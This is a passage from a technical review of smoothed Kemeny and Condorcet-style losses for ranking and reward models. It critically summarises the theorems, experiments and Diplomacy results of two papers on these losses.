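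With a free score for each response, the loss has no minimum at finite scores unless all rankings tie. A random ranking drawn from the previous section's Plackett-Luce model with scores r/τ places j above i with probability σ((r_j − r_i)/τ). The total smoothed loss is therefore the average disagreement of such rankings, which can't be lower than that of a Kemeny ranking. Spreading the scores further apart in the Kemeny order brings the loss closer to this lower bound. Dividing by a smaller τ has the same effect as scaling up all the scores, so the temperature matters only if something else, such as a fixed range or a penalty, limits the scores.

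### Differential Voting

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes the smoothed loss for reward models under the name Soft Kemeny. The paper proves that, for fixed parameters, the average loss approaches the average pairwise disagreement as the temperature τ falls to zero, provided no scores tie. It also proves that if training finds the best parameters at each temperature, and these converge to a limit without ties, the limit gives the ranking with the least disagreement among those the model can produce. For a linear model, this is the linear Kemeny rule, which can go against a unanimous vote. The paper's summary table nevertheless lists linear Kemeny as Pareto optimal, which contradicts Ge and colleagues' 20-response example.

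The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent will find those parameters. An and colleagues discuss the vanishing slope only for pairs that the model confidently gets right, where they consider it desirable.

They also propose a Soft Copeland loss,

−y × tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ²,

where Δ is the first response's score minus the second's, and y is 1 if the annotator preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The number β controls how sharply the curve rises, and λ penalizes large gaps. The name is questionable. With a very large β and a very small λ, the loss is −1 for a pair in the right order and 1 for one in the wrong order, so minimizing it also minimizes the Kemeny disagreement. Their limit theorem recovers Copeland counts from the model's own scores, not from the annotators' majorities.

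The experiments use artificial preferences among five, seven or nine options, with a separate score for each option. An and colleagues report that Soft Kemeny came substantially closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did. When they mixed groups with different preferences, Soft Kemeny always ranked the Condorcet winner first, whereas Bradley-Terry often did not.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

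In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues had already used the same sigmoid loss to rate game players and AI systems. They keep each rating within a fixed range, usually 0 to 100, and prove that any ratings that minimize the loss give a Condorcet winner the highest allowed value. Raising the winner's rating always reduces the loss, because the winner has a positive margin over every other option.

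The theorem doesn't rule out a tie at the top. In the earlier example of five annotators, A is the Condorcet winner but B has more votes in total. If the allowed range is less than about 2.9 times the temperature, A and B both get the highest rating. With a range of 0 to 100 and a temperature of 1, A gets 100, B about 51 and C 0.

Lanctot and colleagues tested gradient descent on real votes from PrefLib. On 865 sets of votes with up to ten options, they could compare the results with exact Kemeny rankings. On average, between 0 and 4.3 percent of pairs were in a different order, depending on the number of options. When a Condorcet winner existed, the method ranked it first at least 92 percent of the time with up to 500 options, but only 56 percent of the time with more than 500. Since the loss is lowest when the Condorcet winner has the maximum rating, the failures suggest that training often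 stopped short of the minimum.

In simulated tournaments with 20 players, the method came closer to the true order than the alternatives when at least 59 percent of the pairs had never met. A larger test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven, with 52,958 players in all. On games held out from training, these methods got the following number of pairs wrong, out of 21 per game:

| Method | Pairs in the wrong order |
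|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young loss | 8.05 |
| Sigmoid loss | 8.10 |
| Elo | 8.34 |
| Copeland | 8.34 |

Elo is a rating system based on the same formula as Bradley-Terry. The figures for the first two methods are their lowest errors on the test games, before the errors rose again, which makes these methods look slightly better than they are. The Fenchel-Young loss is a convex alternative that compares positions in a ranking and does not always put a Condorcet winner first. It did at least as well as the sigmoid loss, so the advantage over Elo is not clear evidence for the Kemeny objective.

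Neither An and colleagues nor Lanctot and colleagues tested the sigmoid loss on a language model reward model. Both learned a separate score for each option, so their experiments don't show how the loss behaves when a large network scores new text. Lanctot and colleagues mention language model training only as future work.
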